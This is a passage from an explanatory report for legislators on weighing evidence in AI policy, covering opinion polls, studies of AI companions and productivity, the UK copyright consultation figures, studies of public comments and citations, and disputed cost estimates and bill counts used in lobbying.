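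Supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 could each cite their own poll as public opinion, but respondents were mostly reacting to how each poll described the bill. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few small start-ups had reason to fear it. Respondents who heard only about its safety tests, however, had no reason to object. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

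A pollster can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of a sample, as AI Impacts did in its survey of researchers. Support for a bill is probably real if it persists whether the bill's supporters or its opponents wrote the description. A legislator who receives a single percentage should ask for the full question and any questions that came before it, since those can influence the answers. Government consultations need the same care, because they can become unplanned polls when officials count the replies.

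### Loneliness and AI companions

Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the number of participants as more than 16,000, while a Russian news report, *Друзей заменяют алгоритмы?* (Antipov, 2026), gives 15,925. A third of participants had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness than the others. Despite its size, the survey leaves the cause of that loneliness unknown.

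The researchers warned against reading this as evidence that AI companions make young people lonely, though it could easily be presented that way at a hearing. Loneliness could instead lead young people to use AI companions, or something else, such as having no trusted adult nearby, could cause both. The survey of depressive symptoms by Perlis and colleagues has the same limitation. Surveying a million people instead of 16,000 would measure the association more precisely but would not rule out any of the three explanations. The title of the launch page on Gallup's website also names Pinterest, a social media company, so a legislator would want to know what part it played in the research.

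Following the same people over time helps somewhat. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness appeared to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that use appeared to make them lonelier later. If both effects are real, a survey taken on one date cannot separate them.

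An experiment can separate them if some participants go without AI, which nobody did in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely than the others, spent more time socialising and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was modest, and one that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if giving up AI had no effect. It was still present two weeks after the group had gone back to using AI.

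This trial is better evidence of cause than Gallup's data, but its sample was about 25 times smaller and it studied a different habit. About 84 percent of participants used AI mainly for productivity, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The trial therefore does not show how an AI companion affects a lonely 15-year-old. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who expected a break from AI to be good for them may have reported feeling better because of that expectation.

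### Perceived and measured productivity

Legislators often hear how much time AI saves workers, both from companies that warn against slowing its adoption and from people who fear job losses. Many of these figures are workers' own estimates. In 2025, the nonprofit METR tested whether workers can accurately judge how much time AI saves them.

In a study by METR (2025), sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (plausible range 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR considered the finding that people misjudge the speedup much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down.

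The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 percent less, though in both groups the range of plausible results included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. Although the trial was randomised, this self-selection excluded the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. The tools have improved a great deal since, so neither trial is a guide to how they affect developers' speed at the end of 2026.

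METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the phrasing. AI can let a researcher make a chart in an hour instead of a week, but without AI she might never have made it. An official who multiplied national output by the answers about speed would count that chart as a week's work.

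About 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but nobody had timed the survey respondents. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated how much more valuable their work had become.

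## Responses to public consultations

A consultation is a government's invitation to comment on policy options or draft rules before it decides. Anyone can reply, and officials cannot calculate a response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. A count of the replies is therefore weak evidence of public opinion. The content of the replies is more useful, because people a rule would affect often notice problems that its drafters missed. Many people misread the count of replies to the UK consultation on copyright and AI, but a practical objection raised in the replies helped to change policy.

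### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025, the UK government consulted the public on whether AI developers should need permission to train their models on books, music, pictures and other copyrighted works. It offered four options: leave the law as it was, strengthen copyright so that developers needed a licence in every case, create a broad exception allowing training without permission, or create an exception from which copyright owners could opt out by marking their works in a way that software can read. The government said at the start that it preferred the last option.

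The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online portal and 1,410 by email. The government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Statement of Progress*, published in December 2025, gave percentages only for the portal responses, with a total of 10,112. For the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, officials also tried to record the preferences of people who had sent emails.

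| Option | Portal only | Portal and emails |
|---|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception without opt-out | 0.5% | Very few |

The fall from 88 to 81 percent is larger than it looks, because emails were only an eighth of the responses. If the government calculated both figures as shares of all responses, the number of emails that chose licensing in all cases was about

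0.81 × 11,520 − 0.88 × 10,110 ≈ 430

or 30 percent of the emails. A similar calculation gives about the same share for leaving the law as it is. The two options had much in common, however. UK law already requires a licence for most commercial AI training done in the country, and many people who chose licensing in all cases mainly wanted easier enforcement and a duty on developers to disclose their training data.

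Interested organisations had circulated template letters and survey answers, and more than 3,000 responses followed them. The government counted each one separately. Leaving them out would not have changed the order of the options. Suppose that exactly 3,000 came through the portal and that all of them chose licensing in all cases. Its share of the remaining responses would be

(8,900 − 3,000) / (10,110 − 3,000) ≈ 0.83

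or 83 percent. But this figure too would describe only the people who decided to reply.

The government attributed the split partly to the large response from individual creators and the creative industries. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions, but there were far fewer of them. The counting method also mattered, because a trade association representing hundreds of companies counted as one response, the same as a single illustrator.

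The 88 percent is good evidence of how strongly creators felt and how well their organisations could mobilise them. Thousands of people answered a technical consultation within ten weeks. During the same period Pact, a trade body for independent film and television producers, urged its members to use a campaign service to write to their MPs by the day the consultation closed. The British Copyright Council carried an appeal for the public to support the "Make it Fair" campaign. A minister planning an opt-out exception could conclude that it would meet determined opposition, but would need to survey a random sample to learn what the public thought.

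### How campaigners and Parliament used the figure

Many people who quoted the result treated it as a poll. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* claimed in its headline that just 3 percent of "the public" agreed with the government. It also reported that the opt-out exception had the least support, although the broad exception had less. eWeek's *UK Creative Industries Win Massive AI Copyright Victory* called the consultation a survey and applied the 88 percent figure to all 11,500 respondents, although it covered only those who used the portal.

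Campaigners were mostly careful to speak of respondents. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained, a critic of the proposed exception, told the music news service CMU (2025) that the message "could not be clearer". Paul Fleming, head of the performers' union Equity, announced 95 percent support for strengthening or maintaining copyright, according to Broadcast's *Almost nine in 10 respondents advocate for rights protections on tech*. He added the figures for licensing in all cases and for leaving the law alone, which is reasonable because supporters of both options wanted developers to need permission. The total would have been 91 percent with the emails included.

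Parliamentarians used the consultation to argue both for waiting and for acting. In June 2025 a minister resisted calls in the House of Commons to commit to a draft bill, arguing that officials were still working through a "huge number" of responses and that legislating early would disregard the effort people had put into them (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*). After the results were published, Baroness Keeley, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, cited the overwhelming majority of respondents at a January 2026 hearing and asked ministers to rule out a broad exception, as Australia had done (the committee's *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). The committee later repeated the 88 and 3 percent figures in its own report, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze*.

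### Why the government dropped its preferred option

Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the Lords committee that starting with a preferred option had been a mistake. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, agreed that it was probably the wrong approach. The government's stated preference gave campaigners one proposal to defeat, which may have made the consultation replies more like votes.

On 18 March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out exception, citing strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and unsettled law in the United States and the EU. It also did not adopt the option that 88 percent of respondents chose. It proposed no immediate change to the law on AI training and planned to work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data, although many creators had asked for a legal duty to disclose it.

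The written answers gave a better reason to doubt the opt-out exception than the count of responses did. Creators' groups argued that small creators would struggle to mark every copy of their work, so developers could use most of it without paying. Several AI developers argued that if opting out became easy, most owners would do it and the exception would achieve little. Together, these objections imply that making the opt-out work for creators would defeat the purpose of the exception. Oliver Ilott, a senior official, gave the Lords committee an example of the technical difficulty. If a blogger quoted a novel in a review, a developer's software could not tell from the blog which paragraph belonged to a novelist who had opted out.

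Nandy admitted that the government had not anticipated or fully understood these problems before the consultation. One respondent who understood the subject would have been enough to alert officials to them, so it does not matter that the respondents were unrepresentative.

The responses were much weaker evidence of each option's economic effects. The Independent Publishers' Guild wrote that 39 percent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions. The figure is relevant, but it comes from an organisation with an interest in showing that licensing already works. The Startup Coalition predicted that developers would train on British data abroad whatever British copyright owners decided. The number of respondents who agreed would not show whether that prediction was correct. The UK government concluded that its evidence on how copyright affects AI development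 in the country was still limited and uncertain, and its impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits.

### Who replies in other countries

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations in three countries whose governments publish the comments they receive. Australia's 2023 discussion paper on responsible AI drew 510 submissions, of which the government published 447. A 2024 US request for comment on AI models whose weights anyone can download drew 326, and Colombia's consultation on a plan for adopting AI ethically drew 73.

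The mix of respondents differed even more between countries than the totals did. Individuals sent 74 percent of the American comments and 36 percent of the published Australian ones. In Colombia, 57.5 percent of respondents came from universities and other academic bodies, so the government heard mainly from specialists. About a third of the American individuals were anonymous, so nobody can check their expertise or interests. These commenters strongly favoured open models.

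Aaronson and Moreno criticize the consultations because under 1 percent of each population took part and no government advertised widely. The low share matters less than it seems, because even a good opinion poll reaches far less than 1 percent of a country's people. Advertising would have brought in more people, but still only those who cared enough to write. The comparison between countries is also uneven, since the US request concerned a narrow technical question while the Australian paper covered AI regulation in general. Aaronson and Moreno's conclusion that officials were "unwilling and unable" to respond to what they heard goes beyond what public documents can show about motives.

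Comparing groups of respondents is a safer use of consultation responses. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) does this with responses to consultations on what became the AI Act. All types of organisation wanted some regulation, but businesses worried less about AI's downsides and favoured laxer rules than other respondents. The difference was greater in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) maps the perspectives of different groups in submissions on AI to the US government. Legislators can use such studies to learn which positions organised groups hold, but a group's share of the respondents may differ from its share of the population.

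### What American commenters cite

Some replies cite research, which officials can check. Tran and colleagues studied these citations in American comments on AI to find out whether companies use their technical knowledge to dominate what regulators read. They searched the US government's official journal for AI-related dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. Of the 208 results, they kept 40 that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These came from ten agencies.

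Tran and colleagues removed comments under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which cut the total from 13,698 to 2,664. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each citation and the sentence it supported, with separate instructions for comments that used hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To check the results, they marked 101 comments by hand. About 80 percent of what the model extracted matched their markings, and the model found between 81 and 90 percent of what they had marked.

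They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and other websites, and compared six types of commenter. Because longer comments contain more citations, they used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. A value of 2 in the table means twice as many citations as in a business's comment.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
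| Business | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 (no clear difference) |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Trade associations and businesses cited similarly few research articles, but trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies writing informally and their associations making the legal case.

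Preprints made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research articles, counting any paper that had not passed peer review when the comment was submitted. No type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than the others. About 43 percent of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and the newer ones may still do so. An official who considered only peer-reviewed work would have excluded about two-fifths of the citations to research articles, including many to papers that later passed peer review.

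More than half of the commenters in the analysis of self-citation cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so officials cannot identify heavy self-citers by type of organisation. Preprints made up 64 percent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5 percent of universities', though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

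Tran and colleagues seem justified in concluding that businesses are not overwhelming regulators with technical information, at least through comments, though companies also have lobbying and other channels. Their evidence is weaker for describing civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to policymakers, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them, terms they borrow from the political scientist Roger Pielke. They counted citations without examining how commenters used them, so a campaign group that cited fifty studies, all on its own side, would look like an honest broker. A company describing what a rule would cost it might have only its own accounts to cite, but those could be exactly what the agency needed.

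More than half of the citations were to websites, which can be anything from a technical report to a blog post. Another limit is that the comments went to federal agencies, not Congress. They show what reaches the officials who write detailed rules and plans, but members of Congress may never see them.

### Whether comments change rules

Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the citations had any effect. Findings from research on American rulemaking in general are mixed. Tran and colleagues summarise a 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that when agencies mentioned a comment in a final rule, they had made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court.

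*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results. The researchers gathered 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, on all subjects, and used language models to link them to the provisions of proposed and final rules. Agencies took wording directly from 11 percent of the comments linked to provisions they had modified, and from 26 percent of those linked to newly added provisions.

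The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. Love started from all the comments that agencies mentioned, whereas Spangher and colleagues counted only comments linked to provisions that had changed. Spangher and colleagues' result also depends on a model's judgement that wording came from a comment. People checked 70 such cases and confirmed 80 percent. Similar wording does not prove influence, since the agency might have made the change anyway.

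### Campaign letters and AI-written comments

In a mass comment campaign, an organisation distributes text that supporters send under their own names, sometimes with small edits. Tran and colleagues print two comments from one such campaign, one by an animation artist and the other by the owner of a small animation company. Both writers call themselves "an everyday American" and make the same case against copyright exceptions for AI companies in nearly the same words.

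Governments and researchers handle template letters differently, and this can change the numbers that reach legislators. The UK government counted every template response in its percentages. Tran and colleagues deleted any comment whose text was at least 90 percent the same as another's in the docket. Spangher and colleagues grouped similar comments and analysed a representative of each group. Deleting copies suits a study of arguments, because a repeated argument adds no information, but it would be wrong in a study of how many people a campaign can mobilise. American agencies have less reason to count, since courts expect them to respond to significant comments however many people sent them. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules.

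Fake submissions can also inflate the number of comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including millions that a college student had used software to submit under invented names. Language models make this kind of deception harder to detect because a campaign can now give each supporter a differently worded letter, and a test for shared text would treat the letters as independent.

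Most people who use AI to write a comment probably do so to express a view they hold, but the AI may change what they say. Spangher and colleagues gave language models proposed rules, asked how each should change, and compared the answers with real comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched points that people had made. The models criticised proposals in broad terms, offering fewer specifics and citations than people did and little personal experience. Most models also leaned towards the government's side, agreeing with up to 68 percent of government commenters' claims but as few as 26 percent of labour unions' claims. Asking a model to adopt a persona did not remove this lean.

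The test covered American regulation in general and measured what models produce when nobody tells them what to say. A nurse who gave a chatbot details of what had happened on her ward might get a better letter than she could have written alone. But if she asked only for a comment on the rule, an official would probably receive general points that other people's chatbots had also made, and would learn nothing about the ward.

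### AI tools for sorting responses

Responses to large consultations take a long time to read. The UK government promised that a person would read every response on copyright and AI without automated tools, and it assembled about 80 officials to do so. They noted the themes in each answer and whether it was positive or negative. The results came out almost ten months after the consultation closed. Governments elsewhere have begun to use AI for this work, and at least seven US federal agencies report using it to help analyse comments.

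A tool that reads consultation responses can invent text, mislabel real text or miss an important passage, and accuracy tests often cover only one of these errors. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analysing responses to the European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law that would cover practices such as addictive design. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, identified the topics in each of 4,322 submissions and had to copy out at least one supporting quotation for every topic. Of nearly 21,000 quotations, 99.1 percent matched the source, so about 190 may have been invented or altered.

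The 99.1 percent figure shows that the quotations are real. But the model could copy a sentence accurately and still assign it to the wrong topic, and Bertaglia and colleagues left a systematic evaluation of the topics for future work. Missed passages are another problem, because the system removed paragraphs that looked like noise from the longer documents before the model read them. This filter worked poorly on tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements, where organisations may put their most specific proposals.

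An advantage of the system over a fixed checklist is that the model could add topics the Commission had not listed. It found complaints about payment companies blocking lawful purchases and about buyers losing access to digital goods. It also produced 1,458 overlapping labels for such topics, which the researchers had to merge into 224, partly by hand.

The UK government has its own tool, Consult, and in May 2025 it announced the first test on a live consultation. The Scottish Government had asked about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and received more than 2,000 responses. Consult proposed themes, officials corrected them, and the tool then sorted the responses. Officials also read every response themselves, and the government reported that the results were nearly identical. This is encouraging for summarising what most people wrote, but less reassuring for finding a flaw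 that only one reply identifies, since a single reply does not form a theme.

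## Lobbying papers and commissioned studies

A lobbying paper explains what an organisation wants from a law and why. Organisations often back their papers with a commissioned study, which is research paid for by a party with an interest in the result. Legislators have good reasons to read both, since they arrive while a bill can still be amended, discuss particular clauses and are free. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbyists mostly supply free labour and information to legislators who already agree with them, and change few minds.

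Firms also know things that outsiders cannot easily find out. *The Executive Brief* (2025), from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies and other industries, describes a consultancy that built a tool to help a government agency screen job applicants. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test such tools for bias, which can mean handling data on applicants' ethnicity, but the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, restricts the use of that data. People drafting one law at a time can easily miss such a conflict. The brief presents the conflict as forcing the company to abandon the project, but it omits an exception in the AI Act that lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect bias. Lawyers disagree about how far the exception reaches, so the problem may be real, but a legislator who read only the brief would not know about the exception.

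### How a paper can mislead without lying

A trade association that asks its members for examples of harm from regulation will not get a representative picture of its effects. In the opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE's director general Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl described a manufacturer whose night-time production kept stopping because animals set off its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but gave up after looking at what the AI Act required. She did not name the company, so readers cannot check whether the camera had other problems. She also listed data protection impact assessments as a burden, although DIGITALEUROPE's own brief acknowledges that the GDPR already requires them.

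Worst-case assumptions are harder to spot because they often depend on the word "could". Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that a car company's staff were creating 300 small AI apps a week, and that the AI Act could treat each one as a new generative AI model needing its own documentation. This is very unlikely under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, because a company that modifies a model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Rewriting prompts or adding company documents uses far less.

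Readers who do not know who paid for a paper cannot allow for its bias, and they lack one of the main reasons to check its figures. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that Facebook was helping to launch the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that argued under its own name against tighter rules for technology companies.

### The €31 billion claim

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Benjamin Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

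The raw numbers came from a study that the Commission had commissioned from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) assumed a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They multiplied the time for each task by an hourly wage of €32, then added purchases such as security tests and extra staff. The total was €29,277 a year for each system, or about 17 percent of its development cost.

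To get from one system to the whole economy, they used market forecasts of AI investment and assumed that the EU had 22 percent of the world total. With the faster of two growth forecasts, the cost of applying the requirements to every AI system in the EU from 2021 to 2025 would be, in billions of euros:

2.66 + 3.83 + 5.51 + 7.93 + 11.41 = 31.34

This reproduces Mueller's headline figure, but it covers every spam filter and shopping recommendation in Europe, when the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Renda and colleagues had gone on to make two adjustments. They assumed that 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, and they subtracted work that companies would do without a law, such as checking that a product is accurate. That discount grew from 9 percent of the cost in the early years to 36 percent in 2025. Adding up their yearly figures gives these five-year totals for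 the EU:

| Assumptions | Faster growth | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI system, no discount | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| Every AI system, with discount | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| High-risk systems only (10 percent), with discount | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

On the study's own assumptions, the cost was at most about a thirteenth of the amount claimed. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply published that September, made both corrections and called the €31 billion figure grossly exaggerated. CEPS was defending its own work, but anyone can check the calculation using the study's tables.

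Mueller stood by his forecast. He told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary, and that the sectors with high-risk uses made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. CEPS had a good answer, which was that the draft Act listed particular uses and not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not a timetable planner. Even if Mueller were right about the 35 percent, the total would be

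0.35 × 24.2 = 8.5

or €8.5 billion. The highest estimate from appliedAI's survey of start-ups, 50 percent, would give €12.1 billion. Mueller also objected to the discount, arguing that if companies already did this work, there was no need for the law. That is a reasonable argument about whether to legislate, but it does not turn existing spending into a cost of the Act.

The study's figures may still be too low. Renda and colleagues wrote that the share of high-risk systems was unknown, and they left out fees for outside lawyers. Most experts at one of their workshops thought the €32 hourly wage the study assumed was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it would raise the upper total from €2.4 billion to €3.3 billion. The study priced certification by an outside body separately, at €16,800 to €23,000 a system. This would add roughly €2 billion if every high-risk system needed it, although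 the Act lets companies check most of these systems themselves.

The largest uncertainty is the cost of the quality management system, a set of documented procedures that every developer of a high-risk product must have. The study estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. Commission staff excluded this cost because they believed most of the companies already had such procedures. For every 10,000 companies that had to start from nothing, the setup cost could be as much as €3.3 billion. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller said his figure took these systems into account, but the study's table reaches €31 billion without them. Nobody in the dispute counted the companies that lacked a system, which would have been more useful to legislators than either total.

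### From estimate to slogan

Mueller also put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, apparently by adding the highest set-up price to a year's maintenance. In 2022 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for a new impact assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. He wrote that the cost was at least €400,000, turning a maximum into a minimum, and calculated that this would cut an average small or medium-sized company's profits by 40 percent. Most of the €400,000 is a one-off payment, however, so in later years the same company would lose about 7 percent of its profits. Voss cited the Commission's study but not the think tank, although one of his sentences is almost identical to one that Tech Monitor had attributed to Mueller.

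DIGITALEUROPE's 2025 brief was more careful in counting only high-risk products, but it put the annual cost of the AI Act at €3.3 billion, which is the study's highest estimate for the whole world in 2025. The study's figure for the EU was €726 million. Bonefeld-Dahl's March 2026 article repeated the 40 percent loss of profits and gave the €3.3 billion as DIGITALEUROPE's estimate, and its headline still used the €31 billion figure. CEPS had published its correction almost four and a half years earlier.

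Newspapers and legislators rarely trace a figure back to its original source, though a committee clerk could do so in an afternoon. The most useful things to check are which population the figure covers, which years it adds together, and whether the words "up to" were dropped when it was repeated.

### A thousand state bills

In the spring of 2025, the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters argued that companies faced conflicting state laws and pointed to the more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned a House subcommittee in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025) that state laws modelled on the EU's could leave the country with fragmented rules. He also said that the AI Act labelled entire sectors as high-risk, a reading that CEPS had corrected in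 2021.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. A week later, the law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) still described the proposals as more than 1,000 "AI regulatory bills". The number was accurate, but many of the bills did not regulate AI companies. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 AI-related bills in 2025 and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), classed only 10.5 percent of them as concerning private-sector use. Others dealt with budgets, studies, elections or the government's own use of AI.

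Most bills also fail. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, counted 144 AI laws enacted that year, of which 67 restricted deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Only 28 placed duties on private companies that develop or use AI, so even fewer regulate developers. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gives examples from the rest, including a Mississippi law on an AI task force and a Connecticut law that allows tests of self-driving vehicles. The Future of Privacy Forum's main report, *The State of State AI* (2025), used a narrower definition from the start. So did a tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited to rebut the 1,000-bills claim.

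| Scope of the count in 2025 | Bills introduced | Bills passed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything related to AI (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 |
| Bills that could affect private-sector AI (Future of Privacy Forum) | 210 | 20 |
| General rules for private organisations only, up to July (IAPP) | 56 | 6 |

The consumer group chose the smallest figure available, just as the supporters of the moratorium had chosen the largest. Its count of 56 bills leaves out rules for a single industry, although a health insurer or a chatbot company has to obey those too. PYMNTS (2025), a business news site, reported that about 450 of the year's bills aimed to regulate the private sector. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, estimated that no more than 40 or so proposals a year would matter to developers of the most advanced models, and that most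 of those would fail.

These counts don't show whether state laws form a patchwork, because that depends on whether the laws conflict. Three incompatible laws would trouble a company more than thirty similar ones. Adler reasonably asked critics of state regulation to point out the contradictions. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals on advanced models had failed by June 2026, while more modest ones resembling existing industry practice had passed. It also found that the same four measures kept recurring. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) found that 33 of 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or users of AI, and that only 12 states had passed such a law.

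Lobbyists may still be right that differing state laws burden companies. Similar laws can have different definitions and deadlines, and a small company may need a lawyer to compare them. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* cites a tally of more than 1,500 bills for 2026, so more conflicts may follow. A company could estimate the cost of complying with the laws already in force, which would persuade a careful legislator more than a count of bills.

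### Measuring access and influence

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Researchers can rarely observe it directly, because they cannot see what a law would have contained without the lobbying. Instead, they measure access, compare texts or collect reported cases.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. These numbers come from the Commission's own disclosures, so the group's opinions do not make them less reliable. But at that time the Commission published only the meetings of its most senior people, and lower-ranking officials do much of the drafting. Companies also have more to discuss, since the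 duties fall mainly on them. The count is good evidence of who had the chance to persuade officials, but it does not show who succeeded.

In January 2026 the Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, compared companies' positions with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws that the Commission had proposed without a full impact assessment. Such a comparison can show that officials gave companies what they wanted. To establish that lobbying was the reason, researchers would also have to rule out other explanations and count the requests that officials refused.

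DIGITALEUROPE's brief, published two months before the Omnibus, illustrates both difficulties. DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to delay the rules for high-risk systems until a year after technical standards were ready, and the Omnibus did tie the start of those rules to the availability of standards and guidance. But the standards were late, some national governments also wanted a delay, and the Commission had already promised to cut companies' reporting duties by at least 25 percent. DIGITALEUROPE also asked for machinery and medical devices to move to a more flexible part of the Act. Bonefeld-Dahl was still making that request in March 2026, so the Commission's proposal had evidently not granted it.

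Political scientists measure lobbying success by recording what each group wanted on a sample of laws, including what it was refused, and comparing that with the outcome. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall did this for 70 European proposals from 2008 to 2010 in *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), and found that business was on average less successful than citizen groups. New EU laws usually add rules that business would prefer to avoid, so it can lose ground overall even while weakening the details. The sample predates AI legislation, but the result is a reason not to infer influence from meetings.

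Birhane and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news stories. These patterns help a legislator recognise the forms capture can take, but they do not show how common it is, because journalists write about suspicious contacts more often than routine ones. A story about a company's efforts also may not establish that they worked. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen raised agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Comparing legal texts would not detect this influence.

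Industry responds that officials need to hear from the people who must make a rule work. DIGITALEUROPE, which says its members represent more than 45,000 businesses, wants a permanent industry council to advise on the AI Act. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a company can give technical advice and pursue its own interest in the same meeting.

European developers much smaller than the large American companies also lobbied. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany pressed for lighter rules, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. Governments that wanted national champions had their own reasons to listen. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the large American companies benefited anyway, and pointed to the partnership between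 Microsoft and Mistral announced in February 2024. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models.

### Safety groups and the creative industries

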